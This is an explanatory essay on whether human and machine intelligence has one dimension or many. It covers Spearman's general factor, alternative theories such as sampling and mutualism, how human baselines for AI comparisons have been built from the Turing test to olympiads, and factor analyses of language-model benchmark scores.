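# Measuring machine and human intelligence on many dimensions, and the case against dates for superintelligence

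## What would it mean for intelligence to have one dimension or many?

Psychologists have measured human intelligence with batteries of tests since the early twentieth century, and AI researchers now test computer systems in much the same way. People in both fields disagree about whether the scores reflect one ability or many. On one view, intelligence is a single dimension, like height, so every person and machine has a place on it, and a machine that keeps improving will eventually pass the human level. On the other view, "intelligence" is a collective name for many abilities, and a system may be far better than people at some and far worse at others. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call the single scale the "linear model" of intelligence. They reject it but note that much depends on it. A forecast of exponentially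 growing machine intelligence, for instance, needs some ordering of intelligences to put on the vertical axis.

The forecasts use a few terms that authors define differently. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026), instead defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 definition required a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.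 A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive.

### Tasks, scores and abilities

A task is a particular thing to do, such as translating a passage or finding the next figure in a pattern. A test score records how well someone did on a set of tasks under a scoring rule, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Psychologists can't directly observe a latent ability, such as verbal reasoning, so they infer it from scores on several tests. This inference can be wrong, because a pupil who has seen the exam paper beforehand can get a high score without having the ability.

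In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence by the tests themselves, in a line that Brock quotes: "Intelligence is what the tests test." Under that definition, a score implies nothing about abilities outside the test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise the same difficulty for machines. Language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, but the link between solving such puzzles and being capable more widely has, at best, been established only in humans.

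Even a sound test may rank people by intelligence without measuring how much of it they have. Joel Michell, a psychologist whose 1997 paper Brock discusses, argued that an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts add together as lengths do, and that psychologists put numbers on intelligence without first showing that it meets this condition. An IQ score shows how far a person is from the average of a reference group, which is set at 100. The scale has no true zero, so "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on it. Mineralogists use a similar scale for hardness, on which corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard as corundum. Even if Michell is right, intelligence could still have a single dimension, because a ranking is also a kind of dimension. The remaining question is whether there is one ranking or several.

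### Spearman's table and what factor analysis does with it

The evidence for one dimension in people goes back to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared schoolwork with hearing. His main sample was boys at a preparatory school. He ranked them in four school subjects from their examinations, tested how small a difference in pitch each could hear on a single-stringed instrument, and obtained a ranking of their musical talent. He then calculated the correlation between each pair of measures, and every one was positive. A correlation of 0 means that a boy's place on one measure doesn't help predict his place on the other, and 1 means that the two agree completely.

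| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

This pattern, in which scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, is called the positive manifold. Spearman's main result came from only 22 boys, but later researchers have found the pattern so often that *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* counts it among the most replicated findings in psychology. Spearman also noticed that the correlations shrink in an orderly way towards the bottom right of the table. He inferred that all the measures draw, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

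Factor analysis turns that idea into arithmetic. Suppose that each score mixes one factor common to all the tests with a remainder peculiar to the test in question. A test's correlation with the common factor is its loading, written λ, and two tests should then correlate by the product of their loadings:

r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

With loadings of 0.96 for classics and 0.65 for music, the product is 0.62, close to the correlation of 0.63 in Spearman's table. The analyst looks for the set of loadings whose products come closest to all fifteen correlations. If one set fits well, a single general factor, known in human testing as g, is enough to describe the table. If a cluster of tests correlates more strongly than the products allow, the analyst must add more factors.

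Principal component analysis is a cruder, related method that requires no assumption about causes. It finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between people, then the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In Spearman's table, the first component accounts for about 68 per cent of the variation, compared with about 17 per cent if the six measures were unrelated. Krakauer reports that the usual share in modern test batteries is 40 to 60 per cent.

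Neither calculation settles why the tests correlate. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a real mental capacity that produces it. Hardly anyone disputes the regularity, but people have long argued about whether the capacity exists and how much detail a single number leaves out.

### One factor, several, or a hierarchy

Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist who extended factor analysis to several factors, argued in the 1930s that a handful of primary mental abilities described the data better than one. He at first treated these abilities as independent but later allowed them to correlate. That change made a general factor possible again, because a further round of analysis can extract what correlated abilities have in common.

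John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies accommodated both views by arranging abilities in a hierarchy, with narrow abilities at the base, broad ones such as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and g at the top. The general factor is not just a product of one choice of tests. Krakauer cites a comparison in which independently constructed batteries gave general factors that correlated above 0.95, and g also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. Still, a first component that explains half of the variation leaves the other half unexplained, and two people with the same g can have quite different ability profiles (their scores on each separate ability).

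In *Frames of Mind* (1983), Howard Gardner argued that evolution has prepared people for a number of specific intellectual operations rather than for thought in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on his argument with the example of sight. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers learned when they tried to reproduce it, yet it has nothing obvious in common with solving verbal puzzles. The same is true of grasping with five fingers or responding to somebody's mood. The agreement between test batteries is a weaker reply to Gardner than it looks, because batteries can agree closely while all leaving out the same abilities. It shows that g is stable across the kinds of test psychologists give, which cover a good deal of what people do with their minds but not all of it.

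### Correlation without a single cause

Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, used dice to show that a general factor can appear where none exists. Each of his ten "tests" was a total of several dice. Some dice counted towards only one test and others towards several, but none counted towards more than five. Two tests correlate because they share dice. For example, one test had 20 dice and another 21, with 5 in common, so the expected correlation is 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice, 145 for each of 36 imaginary boys, and applied Spearman's criterion, on which a value of 1 signalled a general factor. The average was 1.04. Thomson concluded that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish general ability from several overlapping factors, though he did not claim that general ability does not exist.

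The sampling theory of intelligence replaces the dice with small mental processes. Any two tests involve some of the same processes, so their scores correlate. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) describe the main objections to the theory, which come from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. The first is that some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although they should involve few processes. The second is that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas the theory predicts a general decline. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence for these objections is robust.

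Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman on different ground. In the mature version of Thomson's theory, the mind holds a pool of elementary "bonds", any of which can contribute to any test, and tests differ in the share of the pool they involve. Tredoux argues that such a pool is just general ability divided into small parts. The algebra supports him, because if two tests involve shares p₁ and p₂ of the bonds, their expected correlation is √p₁ × √p₂, which is the product rule of factor analysis. But the same algebra means that the correlations look alike whether one thing lies behind g or ten thousand, and if it is ten thousand, two people with equal totals can have different bonds.

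Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues introduced in *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006), replaces the shared parts with mutual help during growth. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason, and better reasoning makes new words easier to pick up. Formally, the level xᵢ of each ability changes as

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

where aᵢ is a growth rate, Kᵢ is the ceiling that the ability would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help it gets from ability j. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. Take just two abilities whose ceilings vary equally and independently across people, and let each add a fifth of its own level to the other. The adult levels then correlate at about 0.38, though nothing common to both went in.

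Van der Maas and colleagues point out that mutualism with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same covariances, so a single round of testing cannot separate them, though repeated testing might. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* followed a cohort of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model described the changes better than g-factor theory did. This is decent evidence that the coupling exists at that age, but much weaker evidence that it created the positive manifold. One critic, Gignac, maintains that g is already stable from the age of three, when abilities have had little time to strengthen each other. Van der Maas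 and Kan reject the premise of his argument.

The general factor, g, could be a cause of test scores or only a summary of them. Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate the difference with thermometers and an economic index. Several mediocre thermometers agree because a real temperature determines all their readings, whereas an economic index summarises many figures but doesn't make companies prosper. A century of research has produced no consensus on what the cause behind g would be, so treating g as a summary seems safer for now, though several of the proposed mechanisms may operate together.

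### Rankings that need weights and rankings that do not

An index needs weights, and the choice of weights can determine which system ranks first. The table shows three hypothetical systems with scores on three abilities. The fourth column is an index in which the first ability counts for half and the others for a quarter each. In the fifth column, the second ability counts for half instead.

| System | Ability scores | Equal weights | First counts half | Second counts half |
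|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 40, 60 | 63.3 | 70 | 57.5 |
| B | 50, 80, 60 | 63.3 | 60 | 67.5 |
| C | 95, 85, 70 | 83.3 | 86.25 | 83.75 |

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. C is better than A and B on every ability, so it dominates both and ranks first under any choice of positive weights. The order of A and B depends on the weights. A ranks higher if the first ability has more weight, B ranks higher if the second does, and they tie if the weights are equal.

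The tie also depends on how hard the tests are. Suppose the examiner makes the second test harder, so that A falls from 40 to 20 and B from 80 to 70. Their order on that ability has not changed, but B now wins on equal weights, by 60 to 56.7. Dominance survives any rescoring that preserves the order on each test, but it does not determine the size of the lead. C's lead over A is 16.25 points under one set of weights in the table and 26.25 under another.

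Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that any formula for a single intelligence score is arbitrary, because for every model that yields a precise figure, another that is about as plausible yields a very different one. This seems right for pairs like A and B, at least when nobody has said what the systems are for. An employer who mostly needs the first ability has a good reason to prefer A. The argument doesn't affect which system ranks higher in pairs like C and A.

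How often dominance occurs depends on the number of abilities and how they correlate. If abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems dominated the other would be one in four with three abilities and one in 512 with ten. Positive correlations raise these odds and make the choice of weights less important. In Spearman's table, a total over classics, French and English correlates at 0.85 with a total over mathematics, pitch and music, although the two totals share no tests. A single score therefore works tolerably well for ranking schoolboys across the group, but not for every pair. If one boy excels at Greek and cannot tell two notes apart, and a classmate has the opposite gifts, neither dominates the other, as with A and B.

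## How have machines been compared with people since 1950?

The boys in Spearman's table sat the same examinations and listened to the same notes, so their scores were easy to compare. Comparing a machine with people takes more decisions, because researchers have to choose the task, the people and the conditions, and then decide which score stands for "human". That score, called a human baseline, is the result of a stated group of people on the same test, and the machine's score is compared with it. Since 1950 those groups have ranged from world champions to online workers paid a few dollars an hour.

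### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine succeeds if the interrogator can't reliably pick out the person. Turing reasoned that people who could not tell the two apart would have no grounds for calling only one of them intelligent. Jones and Bergen (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that he suggested a five-minute conversation but did not specify who should take part or what incentive they should have.

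Jones and Bergen ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 each played with and without instructions to imitate an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and doesn't know much about the world. The table shows the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human. Random guessing would produce 50%.

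| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 |

The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. Most could spot it. Some of those it fooled said it was too rude to be an AI.

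Few interrogators questioned witnesses as Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. A witness's ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a human, so a system did better to hide knowledge that a person would be unlikely to have. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly. Their result is good evidence that a model can pass for a human stranger in a short chat. They did not try longer conversations, expert interrogators or a reward for correct answers, any of which might have made the machines easier to identify.

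### Champions at chess, quizzes and Go

Chess offered a more exact comparison. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on results against other rated players. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Under the Elo rating system in chess, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent of the available points, and one rated 400 above about 91 per cent. A program can get a rating by playing rated people, without anyone having to define an average human. Elo ratings come close to measuring skill on a single dimension, but only skill at chess.

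In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Under the Elo formula that score implies a lead of only 58 rating points. If Kasparov had won one of the two games he lost, he would have won the match by the same score. Six games were too few to settle which player was stronger, although later programs were clearly stronger than the best human players. More wins by Deep Blue would still have been evidence only about chess, because it could do nothing else.

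In 2011 Watson, another IBM system, beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the greatest champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The questions covered a huge range of subjects, but the first contestant to press the buzzer gets to answer, so the result depended on reaction speed as well as knowledge. Recalling facts is also a weak sign of wider ability in a machine. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, observe that Google's search engine has surpassed any individual's recall for at least a decade, yet nobody describes it as AGI.

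Go is more complex than chess, and programmers had long found it much harder. Between 2015 and 2017 AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, defeated the world's best players. This was an advance in method, because AlphaGo learned much of its judgement of positions instead of receiving it from programmers. But its wins, like Deep Blue's, only showed that a machine specialised in one game could beat the best humans at that game.

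### One annotator and thousands of crowd workers

For tasks without champions, researchers had to produce the human score themselves. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision teams used for an annual contest. A program had to name the object in each photograph from a list of 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the human error rate was 5.1 per cent and that this figure came from one person.

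That annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, at roughly one a minute. GoogLeNet, the best program of 2014, did worse, getting 6.8 per cent of the same images wrong. A second annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 and got 12.0 per cent wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's rate on that set. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* counts a vision model surpassing "human performance" in 2015 as a milestone. That human performance was the first annotator's error rate.

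The annotators and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes, which the totals don't show. The first annotator's most common mistake was to confuse similar categories, such as the more than 120 kinds of dog, and about a quarter of the annotator's errors came from not realising that a category was on the list. GoogLeNet made errors on small or thin objects, which never caused the annotator to make a mistake. People could also have done much better by working together. On 204 images that both annotators labelled, they were both wrong on 2.4 per cent, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9 per cent.

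Language researchers recruited more people but did not always get a better comparison. The human baseline on SuperGLUE, a suite of ten tests of language understanding, soon fell to eighth place on the leaderboard. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how the creators of SuperGLUE and its component tests had obtained the human scores. On almost every task, people had answered only a sample of the questions that the machines answered. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they answered 100 questions, or 3 per cent of the test. People scored 89.0 and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4, but the human score, based on only 100 questions, has a margin of error of about six points either way.

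Pay also varied between tasks, with workers earning $23.75 an hour on six of them and $3.60 on another, a reading test called ReCoRD. For SQuAD, a separate set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the organisers advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay held scores down. They also found questions on which careful readers would lose marks. One passage said that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel was "true".

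Other choices raised human scores. On most SuperGLUE tasks the organisers took a majority vote of several workers. If five people are each right 85 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 97 per cent of the time. Real workers tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is smaller, but the baseline is still the score of a group rather than a person. Because some faults raised human scores and others lowered them, nobody can correct the old figures by adding or subtracting a few points. The claims of superhuman reading were unsupported, though not necessarily false.

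The machines that beat these baselines were also specialists, trained on each task. Declerck and colleagues cite results in which ChatGPT, without such training, scored 58.0 on a test of cause and effect, compared with 100 for people. Later general-purpose models improved greatly, and developers began to give them exams written for people.

### Bar exams, IQ tests and the olympiad

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, with a score around the top 10 per cent of test-takers. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) also put it in the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could find no official source for the percentile, because the examiners don't publish percentiles. The closest match was a chart from the February 2019 sitting in Illinois.

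Comparing GPT-4 with people who took the bar exam in February makes its score look better, because most of them had already failed the exam in July, and people who retake it score much lower than people taking it for the first time. Martínez compared GPT-4 with other groups, using official averages and assuming that scores follow a bell curve where he lacked the full distribution.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
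|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's summary gives 48th instead of 45th for the last group's overall figure. GPT-4's score is 298 out of 400 in every row, and only the comparison group changes. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice part of that score but doubted the essay grading. The researchers who ran the original test rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. His objection to the February chart still seems sound, and a claim about how GPT-4 compares with lawyers needs a comparison with people who became lawyers.

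Even a correct percentile would not establish what the exam measures. In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users think it measures. A bar exam's construct validity is imperfect even for people, because practicing law doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. Models pose a further problem, because their training material effectively turns a closed-book exam into an open-book one.

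IQ tests raise the same problem more sharply. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, for models from 2023 and 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 for verbal comprehension, above 99.9 per cent of people, and 81 for perceptual reasoning, at the 10th percentile. The other models scored below the 1st percentile on perceptual reasoning. Newer models do far better on a harder test the same researchers built later, so these scores are out of date, but the measurement difficulties remain.

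Part of the test has no equivalent for a chatbot. The researchers dropped the subtests that require a hand, such as copying symbols against the clock, so they could not calculate a score for processing speed. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) had left out the same part because there was no clear way to keep the conditions that make human norms valid. Also, questions that are hard for people may not be hard for machines. When Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote 184 vocabulary questions that favoured rare words, the models did about as well on the rarest words as on the rest. Knowing a very rare word is a sign that a person has read widely and learns quickly, but it may indicate very little about a model.

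Human norms also depend on people getting roughly the same result when they retake a test. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5's scores ranged from 0 to 100 per cent over four sittings of a word puzzle, in which it had to find a word that links three others, such as "soda" for fountain, baking and pop. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023) argues that the validity of human intelligence tests does not carry over to machines at all. That is too strong if it means the scores contain no information, since a model that fails every visual puzzle probably has trouble with images. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel still have good reason to doubt that a machine's IQ score shows wider ability.

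The International Mathematical Olympiad avoids some of these flaws because its problems are new each year. Contestants, who must be under 20, attempt six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, AI models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of the 42 points. In July 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credited the Chinese company RedNote, or Xiaohongshu, with the first perfect score by an AI model. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reported that Huawei also claimed a perfect score. Only seven of that year's 666 human contestants got full marks.

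Companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said it allowed no human intervention and the olympiad's organisers graded the work. If so, the comparison was much better controlled than the one for the bar exam. Deedy Das, an American investor, said four other models also scored 42 when he gave them the problems himself, but his test lacked the same controls. The contestants are gifted teenagers working on problems with known solutions, so a perfect score puts a model at the top of that group but doesn't show how it compares with research mathematicians.

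### How to build a human baseline

The olympiad already has human contestants, but for most AI tests researchers must find people to compare with the machine. Fletcher and Khan note that "human level" could mean the best person at a task, a random person, the average of humanity or even many people together. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who should get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. Such a sample suits claims about general human abilities, but it would be of little use for a test of AI research, on which most adults would score close to zero.

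*TasteVal* (2026) recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before the test. At least two people attempted each task, with the same computing power and time as the AI systems, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is demanding, and it rises with the number of attempts. If two independent experts each have an even chance of reaching a certain standard, at least one of them will reach it three times in four. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) instead paid 424 online workers £15 an hour. They answered an average of 18 questions each in under an hour, and the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

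Deciding which tools people may use in these comparisons has become especially awkward. The workers in that study could search the internet and consult other AI systems, but could not rely on AI alone. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people per task had about four hours to build an AI agent with a coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared their work with agents that Opus 4.8 had built without them. The stronger human attempt won on most tasks, but that person had worked with Opus 4.8. Removing the assistant would make the baseline more purely human but less like the way people now work. In *Position*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose evaluating teams of people and AI, because they want AI to help people more than to imitate them.

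No single design suits every purpose, so disclosing the design matters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what qualifications and resources those people had, and how the human test differed from the machine's. Many older language baselines would fall short of this standard, because their creators often omitted even the number and background of the annotators.

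### Have people moved the goalposts?

People have long complained that the definition of intelligence changes whenever a machine meets it. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", is often credited with remarking that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued, according to Scientific American, that once a machine acquires an ability, people dismiss that ability as mere mechanism to keep humanity special. There is some truth in this. Chess lost much of its standing as a sign of thought after 1997, and few newspapers took notice when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, which had been the field's best-known goal for 75 years.

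The usual reply is that each test was a proxy for something wider, and that a machine's success showed how poor a proxy it was. Chess seemed to require general intelligence because every strong player was a person, and people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. In 1979 Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue proved him wrong, and people who then thought less of chess as a test were learning from evidence. In Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton makes the same point with a calculator, which is far better than people at arithmetic but much less capable at higher mathematics.

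This reply is convincing about Deep Blue but less so about recent models. The same model can now sit a law exam, write software and solve olympiad problems, so its success at one of them is no longer isolated. Fletcher and Khan regard parity on any well-defined task as evidence only of specialised competence, yet they accept that the range of contexts in which one system performs plausibly is new. Dismissing each result separately can miss what they show together. But exams and olympiads share features such as clear questions and agreed answers, so a long list of passes may reflect a narrower range of abilities than it appears to. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Axios that he would want to see a machine outdo people on completely new problems, with no data from humans solving roughly the same ones.

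The dispute would be easier to settle if people said before a test what a pass would show. Some companies now have a financial reason to do so. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Part of Microsoft's special access to OpenAI's technology depended on such a declaration.

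## Do the test scores of AI systems share one general factor?

Researchers can repeat Spearman's analysis with machines by treating each AI model as a pupil and each benchmark as an examination. Several teams have done this since 2023, and all found that models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on the others. The first factor is often stronger than g is in people. The teams disagree about how many smaller factors there are, and nobody has yet established why the benchmarks correlate.

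### Three factors in 29 models, one in 591

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on HELM, a broad suite of language tests. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (completing a passage of text) and reasoning. The labels fit only loosely. Scores on arithmetic word problems and pattern-matching puzzles depended strongly on the reasoning factor, but scores on two tests of deductive reasoning hardly did, and a test of common-sense reasoning belonged with comprehension.

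These three factors don't rule out a general factor above them, as in Thurstone's later work on people, because comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. Language modelling and reasoning correlated at only 0.22, and with so few models the true figure could be between −0.14 and 0.53. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts the average correlation between the individual tasks at 0.56.

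A year later, Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results, and removed near-copies and models with very similar names, which left 591. They then compared the models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All 66 pairs of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in human testing. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores.

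Ilić and Gignac had predicted a hierarchy with four broad abilities below the general factor, but the calculation produced negative variances, which are impossible. Models with one or two factors also fitted badly. The model that fitted had a general factor, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading combined, and allowances for three pairs of closely related tests. They chose this model after rejecting three others on the same data, so it needs confirmation on new data. The positive correlations between test scores don't depend on the choice of model.

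None of the 12 tests was spatial, and most came from a single battery, so the 66 per cent figure may be too high. Ilić and Gignac accept this, but they point out that the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, also a narrow set, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. They call their factor "artificial general ability". In their abstract, they leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise a model has acquired from its training material. Krakauer reads them as concluding that it reflects achievement.

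### Eight skills or one factor

By contrast, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks, from spotting paraphrases to graduate-level science, and found eight factors. These factors, which they call skills, include long-document comprehension, specialist question answering and social judgement. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied the same method, a form of factor analysis called principal axis factoring, to 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation.

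The difference comes partly from the tests, because 44 varied tasks can involve more separate skills than ten benchmarks. It also comes from the rule for when to stop adding factors. Maimon and colleagues kept factors that accounted for more variation than a single test contributes, and they wanted the factors together to account for 85 per cent of the variation. The study of 156 models used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than the factors in randomised data. Krakauer mentions a standard objection to the first rule, that it keeps too many factors when the sample is small.

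The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because the same correlations can have more than one description. Suppose that two tests correlate at 0.6. One analyst says that the tests draw on two unrelated skills. The first test has loadings of 0.9 and 0.33 on them, and the second has 0.33 and 0.9. The implied correlation is

0.9 × 0.33 + 0.33 × 0.9 ≈ 0.6

Another analyst says that both tests have a loading of 0.87 on a general factor, and that a second factor separates them, with loadings of 0.40 and −0.40. The implied correlation is then

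0.87² − 0.40² ≈ 0.6

The two analysts' descriptions fit any set of scores equally well, because one is a rotation of the other, like a map redrawn with north-east at the top. Maimon and colleagues require their eight skills to be uncorrelated, so whatever all the tasks have in common is spread across them. Their result is good evidence that a single number leaves out detail, but it isn't evidence against a general factor.

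They also checked whether the eight skills were stable. Removing 30 per cent of the models at random barely changed them. But when they fitted the skills to 48 older models and applied them to 12 newer ones, the prediction error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42. They conclude that newer models differ from older ones mostly in their levels of the same eight skills. That conclusion seems weakly supported, because the error was three or four times as large, and skills outside the eight may explain part of the increase.

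Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six rival structures. They used answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models on six benchmarks, and fitted each structure to repeated samples of the questions. In the table, misfit is a standard measure of how far the correlations implied by a structure are from the actual ones, so lower is better. The last column shows how well each structure predicted answers that the researchers had set aside, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

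| Structure | What it assumes | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark measures its own, unrelated ability | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | A single ability accounts for everything the questions share | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | A general factor acts through six benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Six abilities are distinct but related | 0.05 | 0.73 |
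| Bifactor | A general factor exists beside six unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the benchmark abilities may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, which does well on both measures. The structure with independent abilities fits worst, so the benchmarks clearly share something, and a general factor predicts less well alone than with additions. The choice between the bifactor structure and the hierarchy is much less certain, because their figures are almost identical. The six benchmarks may also not be the right way to group the questions, because the more flexible structures could still fit well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random.

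### How many dimensions the scores need

Counting factors involves a yes-or-no decision about each one. Effective dimensionality avoids that decision by measuring how evenly the variation spreads over the principal components. Each component has an eigenvalue, written λ, which is the amount of variation along it. If the tests are on a common scale, each contributes one unit, so the eigenvalues of five tests add up to 5. The formula is

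d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If one component has all the variation, d is 1. If five components have equal amounts, d is 5.

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 of them had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The first component's share is therefore 4.50/5, or 90 per cent. The eigenvalues add up to 5.03 because of rounding, and the effective dimensionality is

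d = 5.03² / (4.50² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03²) = 25.3 / 20.4 ≈ 1.2

A model's place on one scale thus nearly determines its scores on all five tests, relative to the other models. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found a similar effective dimensionality, 1.7, for the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using a far larger sample of 4,576 models. One of the six, MMLU-Pro, covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics, and the 14 subject scores had an effective dimensionality of 1.1.

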